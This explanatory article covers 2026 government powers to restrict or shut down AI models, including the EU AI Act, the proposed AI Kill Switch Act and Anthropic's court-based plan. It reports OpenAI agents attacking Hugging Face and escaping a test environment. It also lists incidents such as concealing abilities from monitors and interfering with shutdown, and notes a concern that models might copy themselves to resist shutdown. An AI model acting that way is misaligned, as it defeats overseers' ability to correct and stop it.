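Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 93 of the act lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but a company that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

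The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after its own evaluation of a model raises serious concerns. The text does not attach that condition to a withdrawal, so the Commission may be able to take the stronger step on less evidence, if that step is "necessary and appropriate".

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq, 2026) dates them to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives 24 August. Some requests concerned safety and others copyright, and the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern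 mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By early December it had not publicly restricted, withdrawn or recalled a general-purpose model.

A developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, although the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. The developer can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts. These rights reduce the chance of a mistake. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began. A team that size could struggle to examine several advanced models at once.

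### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts.

The bill also asks officials to consider requiring milder corrections, including slowing the service, removing one ability or restoring an earlier version. This closely follows the graduated approach that O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023.

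The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, could order such steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage;
- a model's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitoring system;
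- a loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal its developer did not intend.

A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. If the secretary did not answer, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could then go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

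The bill might not cover the event that its sponsors cited. The draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew what its agents had done, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill defines it as taking place in a controlled environment. Officials could argue that OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once the agents had escaped. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the hacking test still qualified.

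The bill probably would not have authorised the Fable 5 order, because Amazon had reported a weakness in the safeguards, not the kind of incident the bill lists. A power that starts only after an incident can limit further harm but often comes too late to protect the first victims. The bill also appears to exclude companies that only publish a model's parameters, because it covers those that provide access through a hosted service or something similar.

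The duty to maintain a kill switch would depend on a rule from CISA, which the bill gives the agency 90 days to write. CISA has already spent more than four years on the rule for CIRCIA. The emergency power may not need a rule, because the bill defines the incidents that trigger it.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that businesses that rely on a model worry about losing it suddenly. Semafor raises the separate concern that a capable model might resist shutdown by copying itself elsewhere or disabling the switch. This risk makes a legal duty to maintain a switch less reassuring, but it is also a reason to test the switch before anyone needs it.

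### Asking a judge

In September, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, worked on a bill with Ted Cruz, also a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, the negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. The commerce secretary could also demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. The bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, which could have weakened SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

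Everett and Gold (2026) reported on 29 September that bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled. A separate House bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Anthropic asked California for a court-based system in a letter to Newsom dated 15 October. Independent evaluators would report dangers to the state's attorney general, who could ask a judge to suspend the use or further development of a model if there was an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. Companies would pay into a state-run fund for the evaluators, so that they would not choose and pay their own. OpenAI wrote to Newsom the week before to support independent auditors and shutdown controls, but did not propose letting a government block a model.

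News reports differ on Anthropic's position on kill switches. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that the company opposes requiring them and prefers narrower steps, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026), which gives more of the letter's reasoning, reports that Anthropic thinks every leading developer should be able to stop its models quickly. It adds that Anthropic warns that a law focused only on shutdown would give a false sense of security. The two reports are compatible if Anthropic wants developers to have this ability but does not want the law to centre on it.

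Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's involvement, since Commerce shut down its product in June without one. It had also drafted a federal bill that would allow a block only if a model risked killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Commerce would have struggled to show that Amazon's jailbreak created such a risk. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, because a high threshold also protects companies that officials dislike for other reasons.

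### Ordering first or hearing the company first

The main difference between these designs is whether a company gets a hearing before it has to stop its model or only afterwards. Suppose officials think a model has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous. If they order an immediate shutdown and are wrong, the company needs seven days to get the order lifted, which is about the longest the Kill Switch Act's first review would take. If they go to a judge first, the judge takes two days to rule.

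An immediate order causes an average of 6.3 days of needless shutdown (0.9 × 7), while going to the judge first allows an average of 0.2 days of real harm (0.1 × 2). The immediate order is therefore better only if a day of the harm is more than about 32 times as bad as a day without the model. An attack on power grids could easily be that bad, but a chatbot that flatters its users would not be. If the company could get a wrong order lifted in two days instead of seven, the ratio would fall to nine, making an immediate order easier to justify.

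A narrower order also does less harm if it is a mistake. The Kill Switch Act is better than export law in this respect because it requires orders to be proportionate to the incident.

Courts can act quickly, as Microsoft's trademark case showed. But judges know little about AI and would have to rely on evaluators, who would need access to the company arranged beforehand.

A shutdown power that an official can use alone is harder to protect from abuse than one that requires a judge's approval. Under the Kill Switch Act, the same secretary would issue the order and decide the first appeal, and the president can fire the secretary at any time. President Trump was already in conflict with Anthropic when Commerce shut down Fable 5. The bill does require a report to Congress on every order, which Commerce did not have to provide in June. California's attorney general is an elected politician, but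 under Anthropic's plan he would have to persuade a judge.

Technical competence is a problem for every design. CISA has much less experience with AI models than with cyberattacks, and it went through deep staff cuts in 2025. The bill requires the secretary to consult the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI. But CAISI was already part of Commerce in June, and that did not prevent the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards.

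### Where Congress stands

The Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. In November, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Kill switches and mandatory incident reporting are among the leading proposals, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what a final bill would contain.

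Trump said in September that existing laws already gave the government adequate tools. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.
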